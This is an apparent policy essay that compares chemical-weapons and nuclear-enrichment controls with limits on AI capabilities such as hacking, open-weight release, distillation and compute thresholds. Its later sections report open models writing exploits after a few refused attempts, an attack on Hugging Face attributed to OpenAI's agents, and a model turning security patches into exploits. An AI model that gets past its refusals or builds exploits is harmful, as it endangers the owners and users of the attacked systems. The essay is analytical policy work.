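In the 1960s American chemical companies lobbied against the Geneva Protocol, the 1925 treaty against using poison gas in war. By 1990 some of them were refusing to sell the army an ingredient for nerve weapons, and their trade association was helping with the negotiations for the Chemical Weapons Convention. The companies badly needed a better reputation after the scandal over Agent Orange, a herbicide that American forces sprayed in Vietnam, and the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands.

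American chemical companies also had sales to protect. Treaty members could trade Schedule 2 chemicals only with each other, so the companies would have lost foreign customers if the United States had stayed out. The Chemical Manufacturers Association estimated that $600 million a year in sales was at risk, according to the White House fact sheet *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective* (Federation of American Scientists). *Ratify the Chemical Weapons Treaty as a Force Against Terrorism* (Los Angeles Times) reported that the industry had taken part in the talks to protect its interests. The industry also helped draft the inspection rules. Its support is therefore good evidence that these particular rules cost companies little, but it doesn't show much about whether an industry will accept rules it had no part in writing.

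Opponents offered a less flattering explanation. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* warned that companies might sell more dangerous chemicals to countries like Iran. But William Reinsch, a senior Commerce Department official, told senators that the treaty would not require the United States to loosen its export controls.

In a hearing recorded in the U.S. Senate's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, Reinsch also described the burden on business. He expected about 2,000 American plant sites to file declarations. More than 90 percent of them made only unscheduled chemicals and would fill in a three-page form, mostly by ticking boxes. About 140 firms would have to report more, and inspectors would visit about 40 commercial sites a year.

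Kathleen Bailey, an opponent of the treaty who worked at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, said preparing one facility there for an inspection would cost $250,000. As a rough estimate, if all 40 commercial sites spent that much every year, the total would be $10 million, less than 2 percent of the sales the industry feared losing. An ordinary factory would presumably spend less because it has no weapons secrets to hide, though the 140 firms would also have to pay for their paperwork.

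The larger potential cost was espionage. Bailey warned that an inspector could steal a trade secret by wiping a surface with a handkerchief and analysing the residue later. Bruce Merrifield, a former Commerce Department official, put American losses from industrial espionage at $25 billion to $100 billion a year. He didn't estimate how much inspections would add, but even a 1 percent increase would cost at least $250 million, 25 times as much as preparing for the inspections.

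The restricted trade was a small part of the industry's business. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Business backs the CWC*, the Synthetic Organic Chemical Manufacturers Association said its members contributed $60 billion a year to the economy. The $600 million is 1 percent of that. This is only a rough guide to scheduled chemicals' share of total sales, because it compares sales with a contribution to the economy and covers only trade that the treaty would have blocked. Even if the industry had lost all of that trade, it would have kept about 99 percent of its value, and it kept most of the trade because the United States joined the treaty.

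Compliance is cheap partly because inspectors rarely visit most sites. The treaty allows at most 20 inspections a year in any one country for Schedule 3 and unscheduled chemicals combined. The United States has more than 1,800 sites in those groups, so the average site would wait at least 90 years for a visit. Real assurance about all of them would cost both the government and the companies a good deal more.

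### Chlorine in Syria

Gas attacks caused about a million casualties in the First World War, some 90,000 of them fatal, according to The New Atlantis' *The Future of Chemical Weapons*. Chlorine was the first poison gas that an army used on a large scale, at Ypres in April 1915, so it meets one of the criteria for Schedule 3, past use as a weapon. But it isn't on any of the Convention's schedules, presumably because industry makes tens of millions of tonnes a year for plastics, water treatment and other uses.

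Syria joined the treaty in 2013, after a nerve gas attack near Damascus, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. International investigators later concluded that its forces had dropped chlorine on several towns after it joined. One attack, in Douma in 2018, killed 43 people. Syria's government denied responsibility. The other members suspended its voting rights in 2021.

The chlorine attacks in Syria broke the treaty even though chlorine is unscheduled, because their purpose was illegal. Adding chlorine to Schedule 3 would probably not have prevented them. A cylinder holds far less than the 30 tonnes at which declarations begin, and the Syrian government, which was responsible for enforcing the rules, was breaking them.

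Steve Forbes, a magazine publisher who had run for president, made much the same objection at the 1997 hearing. He called the treaty unverifiable and unenforceable because dishonest governments would sign it and cheat. Senator John Kerry answered that no such treaty could be foolproof, and that some system for tracing precursors was better than none. Syria's record supports both arguments, since its government cheated but also gave up a large stockpile that it could have used.

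### Novichok and the slow list

Soviet chemists began developing the Novichok nerve agents in the 1970s, and a Russian scientist, Vil Mirzayanov, revealed the programme in the early 1990s. The Convention's schedules still did not list these agents in March 2018, when attackers used one to poison the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement.

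The members then added the agents to Schedule 1, the first change to the schedules since the treaty came into force. The change took effect on June 7, 2020, about 27 months after the attack. Before the attack, governments had some reason to hesitate over listing the agents, because would-be poisoners could use a public list to choose which chemicals to study. But until the change, no country had to count these agents towards its 1-tonne limit.

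The drafters had tried to keep ahead of chemists by listing whole families of related substances in the schedules. NACWC's *Handbook on Chemicals*, from India's national authority for the treaty, reports that the 2024 edition of the OPCW's handbook covers 2,236 scheduled chemicals that countries have declared. Even so, the agent used in Salisbury fell outside every listed family, and it was already illegal as a weapon only because of the general purpose criterion.

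### From chemicals to AI

Governments could copy this combination for AI. A law could ban using any model, however weak, to develop a weapon, and separately grade capabilities by danger and commercial use. Help with designing new pathogens, which almost no customer buys, would go in the strictest group and be available only to a few approved laboratories. Exploit development would go in a middle group, open only to vetted customers whose work is recorded, much as OpenAI's Daybreak programme already requires. For ordinary programming agents, the largest developers might only have to report what they sell. If the grading missed a dangerous capability, the ban on using models to develop weapons would still apply.

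The convention's trade rule is worth copying too. AI companies object that limits at home will send business to rivals abroad. If members of an AI treaty traded advanced chips and models only with one another, companies would have a reason to want their government to join. This would work only if the members made up most of the market, and they would find it much harder to stop downloads of models than shipments of chemicals.

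The precedent is weaker for the AI capabilities that earn the most money. Restricting Schedule 1 chemicals cost industry little because they had almost no peaceful market. Weapons knowledge in AI models is similar, since perhaps 0.05 to 1 percent of revenue depends on it. But hacking ability and autonomy are more like chlorine, which is dangerous, extremely useful and widely sold. Chlorine is not on the treaty's schedules, so the treaty doesn't show whether an industry would accept tight limits on one of its best-selling products.

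Chemical plants are also easier to inspect than AI models. A factory stays in one place, and Bailey told the senators that traces of chemicals remain on equipment even after thorough cleaning. Only a handful of companies make the most advanced AI models, which is an advantage over 2,000 plant sites. METR also needed only a small team to assess Anthropic's research. But an inspector can't learn what a model can do by looking at the computers, and somebody may be running a copy elsewhere.

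A list of restricted AI skills would be harder to write than a list of restricted chemicals. Every scheduled chemical has a structural formula, so two competent laboratories should agree on whether a sample contains it. But OpenAI and the security company Irregular apparently couldn't agree on whether GPT-6 Astra could break into a hardened system. A list of skills would also go out of date faster. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from models less than six months old, and a regulator that needed 27 months to add a skill would be taking more than four times that long.

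The general purpose criterion might work less well for AI because it relies on quantity as evidence of purpose. Nobody needs 50 tonnes of nerve agent for research, but a vaccine researcher and a poisoner may each need just one good answer to the same question. An AI provider would have to judge purpose from who the customer is and what else they have asked, so it would rely on vetting and monitoring people far more than chemical inspectors do.

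## What does nuclear power show about restricting enrichment and reprocessing?

The Chemical Weapons Convention puts its tightest limits on chemicals that hardly anyone buys. Nuclear power is a harder test, because almost every reactor needs enriched uranium, and a plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs. Governments have let countries have reactors while discouraging them from making their own fuel.

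Only 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 percent, while weapon-grade uranium is above 90 percent, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Uranium Enrichment* (2021). Reprocessing, the other sensitive step, extracts plutonium from used fuel for use in new fuel or a weapon. A country that has reactors but no enrichment or reprocessing plant would have to build one before it could turn its fuel into a bomb.

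### How suppliers came to guard two steps

At first, the United States helped spread nuclear technology. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed sharing it for peaceful use under an international agency, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957. American officials gave research reactors and training to dozens of countries, and in 1955 they published much of what they knew about reprocessing.

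The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. Members without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and accepted safeguards, under which IAEA inspectors check their nuclear material. In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. The article doesn't mention enrichment or reprocessing. Iran claims that it includes a right to enrich, which American governments have generally disputed. But the treaty doesn't forbid members from building enrichment plants that are open to inspectors, so most of the restrictions come from suppliers.

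Suppliers became much stricter after India, which had not joined the treaty, tested a nuclear explosive in 1974. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporting countries began meeting in London the next year and became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1978 they published voluntary guidelines under which members should restrain exports of enrichment and reprocessing technology but can keep selling reactors. Each government applies the guidelines itself.

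The United States also restricted reprocessing at home. In October 1976 President Gerald Ford said the country should stop treating reprocessing as inevitable, and in April 1977 President Jimmy Carter postponed commercial reprocessing indefinitely. He hoped other countries would follow, but France, Britain and Japan carried on. Ronald Reagan lifted the ban in 1981, yet no American company has run a commercial reprocessing plant since. Yamaguchi (2026) reports in *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws* that the United States, Britain and Germany abandoned reprocessing largely because of its cost and technical problems. Carter's ban therefore cost little, mainly because reprocessing was unprofitable.

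A country normally has to sign a "123 agreement", named after Section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act, before it can import American reactors or fuel. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* explains that the partner needs American approval to enrich or reprocess material covered by the agreement.

The United Arab Emirates went further in 2009 by giving up both enrichment and reprocessing. The Obama administration hoped this would set a precedent for later agreements (Aaron Stein, 2009), and supporters now call the commitment the "gold standard". The UAE has since opened four South Korean-built reactors, which supply about a quarter of its electricity.

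### Reactors without enrichment plants

By a rough count, 31 countries run power reactors, and 12 of them have also built enrichment plants, some very small. The other 19 include South Korea, Spain, Sweden and the UAE. Canada and Romania, also among the 19, use reactors that run on natural uranium, but most of the others have to buy enriched fuel. Only France, Russia, India and China now seem to reprocess fuel from power reactors.

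South Korea does not enrich uranium, yet it runs one of the world's largest reactor fleets and sells reactors abroad. In October 2026 an American official called Korean companies' participation in nuclear expansion "almost mandatory" (Park, 2026, *US official calls Korean firms' participation in nuclear expansion 'almost mandatory'*).

Forgoing enrichment is cheap because most of the cost of nuclear electricity comes from building the plant. Fuel typically accounts for 10 to 20 percent, and enrichment for perhaps a third to a half of that. If fuel is 15 percent of the cost and enrichment is 40 percent of the fuel bill, enrichment accounts for 6 percent of the cost of electricity. If buying enrichment abroad cost a country 25 percent more than doing it at home, its electricity would cost only 1.5 percent more. A small country would probably save money by importing, since enrichment is cheaper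 on a large scale.

In the earlier accounting, s (the share of value that depends on the restricted thing) is close to one for enrichment. But imported fuel works just as well, so r (the fraction of that value that substitutes recover) is also close to one, and little value is lost. Nuclear power has grown slowly since the late 1980s, but high construction costs and the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima explain this much better than the rules on fuel.

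### The fear of being cut off

The argument for importing fuel depends on being able to keep buying it, because a reactor that runs out of fuel produces no electricity. Price is a minor concern, since even doubling enrichment prices would add only about 6 percent to the cost of electricity in the example.

Suppose that having its own enrichment plant would raise a country's nuclear electricity costs by 5 percent, and that the country would lose a year's output if its foreign fuel supply were cut off. If the electricity is worth what it costs to produce, the plant pays for itself as insurance only if the country expects a cut-off more than once every 20 years. Storing two years of fuel is cheaper. It would tie up 30 percent of one year's costs, which at 5 percent interest comes to 1.5 percent a year. The IAEA also keeps a fuel reserve in Kazakhstan for countries whose supply fails for political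 reasons, but it holds only about enough for one large reactor.

Some governments worry about relying on foreign suppliers for nuclear fuel. Iran invested in a French-led enrichment company before its 1979 revolution and never received the fuel it expected, which Iranian officials cite as a reason to enrich at home. The United States came to rely heavily on imports, including from Russia, and has now invested about $3 billion in enrichment, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. sees scope for nuclear fuel-cycle cooperation with Korea*. Smaller countries' worries are hard to dismiss when the United States is itself paying to depend less on foreign suppliers.

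South Korea also wants to revise its agreement with the United States so that it can do more enrichment and reprocessing for civilian purposes. It needs American consent to do either with material the agreement covers. Korea JoongAng Daily reported in late October that an American official saw opportunities to cooperate but also "a lot of issues" to resolve. The two governments had discussed civil nuclear cooperation and nuclear-powered submarines in June. By October 30 their follow-up security talks were on hold, with no second round scheduled, according to The Korea Times' *Time to turn ROK-US agreement into action* (2026).

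### Most of the work comes early

The nuclear precedent has a serious weakness as a model for allowing a technology up to a safe level. New Paradigms Forum's *From Rags to Enriches* cites an estimate that enriching uranium to the low level used in reactors takes two thirds of the separation work needed to make it bomb-grade. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation puts the figure at about 90 percent for uranium enriched to 20 percent.

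Enriching uranium from 4 percent uranium-235 to 90 percent takes less work than reaching 4 percent, because most of the unwanted material is removed early. Out of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, seven are uranium-235. If none of the seven are lost, removing 825 other atoms leaves 175, of which 4 percent are uranium-235. Reaching 90 percent then requires removing only about 167 more. The number of atoms removed is only a rough measure of the work.

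A ban on enrichment plants is much stronger than a limit on how far they may enrich uranium. The UAE, for example, gave up enrichment altogether. A country that promises to stop at 5 percent could still enrich further, so other governments have to rely on inspectors to notice a breach and on having enough time to respond.

In 2015, Iran agreed with the United States and other powers to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent. President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in 2018, and by June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* (2026). Iran denies wanting a bomb, but ordinary power reactors use uranium enriched to far lower levels. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025, and another war began in February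 2026.

Before the first attacks, inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily. By November 2026 they couldn't verify the location or condition of Iran's uranium enriched to 60 percent, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). Iran had declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, but never let inspectors in (Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026)). The IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September. That same month, inspectors were able to visit Bushehr, Iran's only working nuclear power plant, which runs on Russian fuel and has never needed the enrichment programme that the wars were partly about.

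### A 5 percent limit for Saudi Arabia

The United States signed a 30-year nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia in July 2026 that doesn't follow the UAE's example. Saudi Arabia can pursue enrichment, depending on the results of a two-year joint study, and the agreement doesn't require it to adopt the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more power to look for undeclared activities. The deal was likely to take effect in December, according to AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026).

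Supporters of the U.S.-Saudi nuclear agreement point to its safeguards. The study must consider proliferation risk as well as commercial viability, and Saudi Arabia may not enrich uranium above 5 percent unless the United States agrees after a separate study, according to War on the Rocks' *The Real U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is Better Than We Thought* (2026). An American nuclear security official has warned that independent enrichment would breach the agreement and endanger cooperation, El Balad reported.

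Critics reply that the later study could raise the limit to 20 percent. Cato Institute's *Three Problems with the US-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) cites a September assessment by American intelligence that Saudi Arabia has not ruled out developing nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) objects that the deal's special inspections seem to apply only to sites where the two countries work together.

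The critics have the better argument on inspections. A 5 percent cap on enrichment leaves a country with perhaps a third of the work of reaching weapons grade still to do, which helps only if someone will detect the country starting that work. The obvious way to cheat is to build an undeclared plant, and the deal gives inspectors less help in finding one than the Additional Protocol would.

An exception for one country also makes the rule harder to defend elsewhere. Within days of the announcement, *US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights* (The Korea Times, 2026) cited the Saudi terms to argue for South Korean enrichment. The UAE can ask for new terms under its own agreement if a neighbour gets better ones.

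### Japan's unused plutonium

Japan is the main example of a country without nuclear weapons that has pursued both enrichment and reprocessing with American consent. At the end of 2025 it had about 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium, 9.9 tonnes of it in Japan and the rest in Britain and France, according to *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (Cabinet Office, 2026). In June 2026 the IAEA concluded that all of Japan's nuclear material remained in peaceful use. So a country can run both kinds of plant under inspection without building a bomb, although Yamaguchi notes that Japan's plutonium would be enough for thousands of bombs.

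Japan has gained little electricity from reprocessing. In 2025 it recovered no plutonium and used none of the plutonium stored in the country, although 1.3 tonnes arrived from France in fuel for two reactors. Construction of its large reprocessing plant at Rokkasho began in 1993 and was due to finish in 1997 (Nuclear Engineering International). The operator has since postponed completion 27 times, according to Adnkronos' *1,450 Tons of Spent Nuclear Fuel Newly Generated in Japan*.

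If Japan gave up reprocessing, it would still lose the place where it plans to send its used fuel, the Rokkasho plant. The cooling pools at its power stations are almost 80 percent full. Utilities could keep more used fuel in dry storage, but they would need communities willing to have it nearby.

### Which AI ability is like enrichment?

Enrichment can be separated from the rest of nuclear power because power companies want the fuel and don't care who runs the enrichment plant. Autonomy is different because a wholesaler that pays an AI agent to process invoices overnight is buying the agent's ability to work alone. A guarded provider would therefore have to supply the same ability that the limit was meant to withhold.

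AI research automation fits the nuclear comparison much better. A hospital that wants a better model for reading X-rays doesn't need to run the research that produces it. A few inspected developers could therefore do automated research while everyone else bought the resulting models, which is close to what MacAskill proposes. Some hacking already works this way, with security companies running OpenAI's restricted models for their customers.

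Limits on AI research also seem to share the main weakness of limits on enrichment, since most of the skill AI research requires is ordinary programming. A company that may sell excellent programming agents but may not build an automated researcher is much like a country that may enrich uranium only to 5 percent, because its permitted work already includes most of the work needed for what is forbidden.

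Foreign buyers would also worry about being cut off, as they were when an American order took Claude Fable 5 off the market in June 2026. A country can store two years' supply of nuclear fuel in case it is cut off, but it can't store access to a model that runs on somebody else's computers. The closest equivalent to a fuel stockpile is a copy of the model's weights, and giving a buyer the weights would be like giving it the enrichment plant along with the fuel.

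Guarded providers would therefore need to make a credible promise of access in return for restraint, similar to Article IV. Providers in several countries would help, as would a capable model run by an international body for customers cut off by their supplier for political reasons. South Korea's complaint suggests the terms would also have to be much the same for everyone.

Even then, an AI provider might strengthen its customers more than a fuel supplier does. A company can use a model's answers to train its own model, whereas a buyer doesn't learn how to enrich uranium by buying reactor fuel.

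## Do limits hold when models can be copied and retrained?

Anyone who gets a copy of an AI model can run it, change it and pass it on, which affects both whether a restriction works and how much it costs. Restricting who may use AI's hacking capabilities would cost a company like Anthropic an estimated 2.5 to 5 percent of its revenue. If anyone can then download a model with the same capabilities, governments can accept this or widen the restriction. Widening it until every model is worse at programming could cost 10 to 19 percent of revenue or more.

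### Easy to copy, hard to recall

If a thief steals a kilogram of uranium, the owner has a kilogram less, and an inspector who weighs the stock can notice. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original untouched. Peter Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the weights of the top open models at about one terabyte, which would take a little over two hours to send over a one-gigabit connection. (Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the later name of the Singularity Institute that Karnofsky assessed in 2012. He isn't the Barnett who co-wrote the Mechanize essay.)

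Destroying a model is also harder to prove than destroying a chemical. Inspectors could verify that Syria's declared chemicals were destroyed, but a developer who deletes a model can't show a rival government that no copy survives, because ordinary training leaves copies on many chips and saves many earlier versions. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

The chips used to train a model are the closest equivalent to an enrichment plant. A leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Governments therefore have a much better chance of stopping someone from training a dangerous model than of controlling its use later.

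### Open models a few months behind

Releasing a model's weights makes its restricted capabilities available without anyone breaking a rule, because users can remove the safeguards. To measure how long capabilities take to reach open-weight models, researchers find the earlier closed model that an open one matches and count the months between the two releases.

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of four months since January on its general index of capabilities. The gap was 8 points, similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag in hacking at four to seven months. On 70 short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take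 an expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from the previous November. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests.

AISI warns against generalizing from these results to other capabilities, so they don't show how soon an open model will match the leaders in virology or AI research. It's also unclear whether the gap is closing. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, which suggests that it is, but Epoch AI's general estimate was three months in October 2025 and has since grown slightly. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open model was six to seven months behind on hacking in October 2026.

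Safeguards did little to restrict the open models. AISI reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task but complied after a few more attempts. The Decoder reported that a newer open model, Kimi K3, helped American and British government testers develop exploits without refusing, although it was far behind the leading American models.

The open models were also cheap. On tasks that both could reliably solve, the open GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and the closed Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the best open models can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's growth. A limit on closed models alone would therefore send some paying customers to open ones, and would delay attackers' access to the restricted ability by a few months.

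The cost of closing this leak depends on the capability. For biological weapons, governments could require developers of open models to filter the relevant knowledge out of their training text, which is cheap and makes that knowledge harder to restore through retraining. For hacking, nobody has a filter that removes the skill without also harming programming ability, so the only sure method would be to ban the release of open models that program well.

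Such a ban would hurt users much more than the largest AI companies. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patient records to anyone, and no supplier can withdraw it. Defenders against cyberattacks would also lose a tool. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during an attack by OpenAI's agents. A critic quoted in the article thinks people overstate this benefit, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't.

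### Learning from a rival's answers

A competitor can copy some of a model's abilities even if the weights are kept secret. In distillation, a developer asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. The copy is imperfect, but making it can be much cheaper than making the same improvements independently.

A model trained this way learns mainly what appears in the stronger model's answers. If Claude refuses to write exploits, its answers contain few exploits to learn from. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 does so much worse at hacking than the leading American models. If that is right, a developer's refusals also slow the spread of the refused skill. But a rival can still use the stronger model's ordinary programming answers to teach its own model to program, then train that model further on hacking tasks.

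Developers can try to block distillation, at some cost in sales. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies that are more than half owned by entities in countries it doesn't serve, such as China, citing distillation as one reason. An executive put the effect on revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to CNA's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*. A loss of $200 million would be about 4 percent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue.

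The ban didn't end the problem. Anthropic attributes 5 to 7 percent of 2026 revenue to customers who broke its rules, but that figure covers more than distillation. The violations also include reselling access and using Claude in countries where it isn't available, such as Russia, according to Sostav's *Anthropic могла заработать до $2,3 млрд на нарушителях правил доступа к Claude*. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* notes that the amendment gave no further detail on distillation. The estimate includes only the customers Anthropic caught.

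EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) points out that this share is not a forecast of what stricter enforcement would cost. Some violators will open new accounts, and some resellers' customers may start paying Anthropic directly. Stricter enforcement would also hurt some honest customers, because a shop that labels ten thousand reviews in an afternoon can look a lot like a rival collecting training data.

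### Permitted systems that help build forbidden ones

The third leak could occur even if nobody published weights or copied answers. A company could use a permitted programming agent to build a system the law forbids. Barnett concludes that restricting only the systems that would themselves do great harm isn't enough. He counts a system as "catastrophically dangerous" if it can cause such harm, if it can substantially help develop a system that can, or if somebody could modify it to do either.

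That definition could cover much of the AI industry, depending on how one reads "substantially". If it covers only models that could do AI research almost alone, probably nothing on sale today qualifies. Barnett seems to mean something like this, since he would let people keep using existing models, which he doesn't consider catastrophically dangerous.

But he wrote this in August 2026, before METR found that Anthropic's pace had about doubled, mostly because of AI. If such a speed-up counts as substantial help, the definition already covers the agents that write Anthropic's code. Largely the same agents bring in an estimated 40 to 75 percent of the company's revenue.

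The part about modification covers even more models, because a developer can give a general model more training or connect it to software that turns a chatbot into an agent. It's hard to think of a leading general model that would clearly be exempt. AlphaFold clearly would be exempt, and so would most of the narrow systems Aguirre likes.

Barnett's reason for such a broad restriction is sound, because a rule that permits the tools for breaking it won't last. But the breadth that makes the rule hold also sacrifices commercial value that a narrower rule would preserve. He can partly avoid this tradeoff by forbidding only the training of new models. Companies would keep today's sales but lose the improvements they were counting on, and most of Anthropic's business plan depends on those improvements.

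### Limiting chips instead

If nobody can reliably restrict a skill, governments can restrict the computing power needed to produce it. Under the plan Barnett describes, countries would prohibit training runs above a set amount of computation. They would move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and inspect one another. MacAskill's proposal also uses a threshold, but would forbid only the runs above it that have certain aims.

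Advanced AI chips share some of the features that make chemicals and uranium governable. A handful of factories produce nearly all of these chips, and a few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power. A hundred thousand chips are also difficult to hide because they need a building and a great deal of electricity.

Inspectors can't tell from the number of chips what a model will learn. Training a better medical assistant could take as much computation as training a model that is better at hacking. Barnett would allow small runs and narrow, safe ones, but inspectors would need a way to confirm that a run is what its owner claims without seeing all of the owner's secrets. He says the hardware for this must advance beyond prototypes and withstand attacks by governments.

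If countries don't trust the monitoring, the last resort he describes is to switch off the chips and let rivals check that the chips have no power. Customers would then lose the models they already use as well as future ones. The cost of the policy could therefore range from slower growth to the loss of nearly all current revenue, depending on how well the monitoring works.

Existing sales would probably survive a threshold that did work. Anthropic's customers move quickly to new models because the new ones are better. If a rule kept every developer from releasing better models, those customers would have nothing better to switch to, so Anthropic's revenue probably wouldn't collapse.

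### A threshold that wears out

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. Barnett cites estimates that the amount needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a government set its threshold at a tenth of the computation a dangerous model now needs, a developer could train an equally capable model under that threshold after about two years at the slow rate, or less than seven months at the fast rate.

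The chips also become easier to hide. A model that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 3,700 after three years at the slow rate, and less than one at the fast rate. The second figure is unrealistic because the model would still have to fit in the chip's memory, but a threshold could clearly become useless within a few years.

Governments could lower the threshold as training got cheaper, but each reduction would cover smaller companies and more harmless projects. Developers might also split a run among many small groups of chips connected over the internet, each within the legal limit. Barnett suggests that governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored groups, or by asking internet providers to look for unusual traffic. A limit on training also doesn't prevent a model from doing better on hard problems by running for longer.

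He thinks a restraint lasting more than a few months would therefore probably also have to restrict research into more efficient training. Governments might regularly interview researchers about their work. A policy that began with a few of the largest data centres would by then affect small computer clusters, internet traffic and what scientists may study. This research also makes harmless AI cheaper to build, so restricting it would raise the cost of products the policy was not meant to limit.

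Barnett gives no estimate of these losses, but he says his immediate recommendations, such as tracking chips and requiring developers to report dangerous abilities, would cost relatively little. That is plausible, because none of them stops a company from selling anything, although he would also limit small buyers' direct purchases of chips and have them rent computing power instead.

### What a few months can buy

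A limit that only delays access can still be worth having. AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models before attackers have the same abilities without safeguards. If defenders with early access repaired half of the remaining serious flaws every four months, a four-month lead would leave half of the flaws unrepaired when an equally good open model appeared, and a seven-month lead would leave about 30 percent.

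But slow updates can waste the lead. On October 29, 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the updates. The exploits cost roughly $1,000 per release.

Defenders also have to repeat the work with each generation of models, because a stronger model may find flaws that the last one missed. A limit that lasts only months helps less against some other dangers. A hospital can install a browser update in an afternoon, but building a vaccine factory takes years, so whether a limit lasts matters much more for biological weapons.

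For hacking, the price of the delay looks reasonable. If the estimate of 2.5 to 5 percent is right, four months of restricted access would cost Anthropic about $570 million to $1.1 billion at its third-quarter sales. OpenAI's Linux fixes cost about $1,270 each, so $570 million would pay for almost 450,000 of them. A government that asks developers to give up that much in sales should make sure someone is paying for the repairs.
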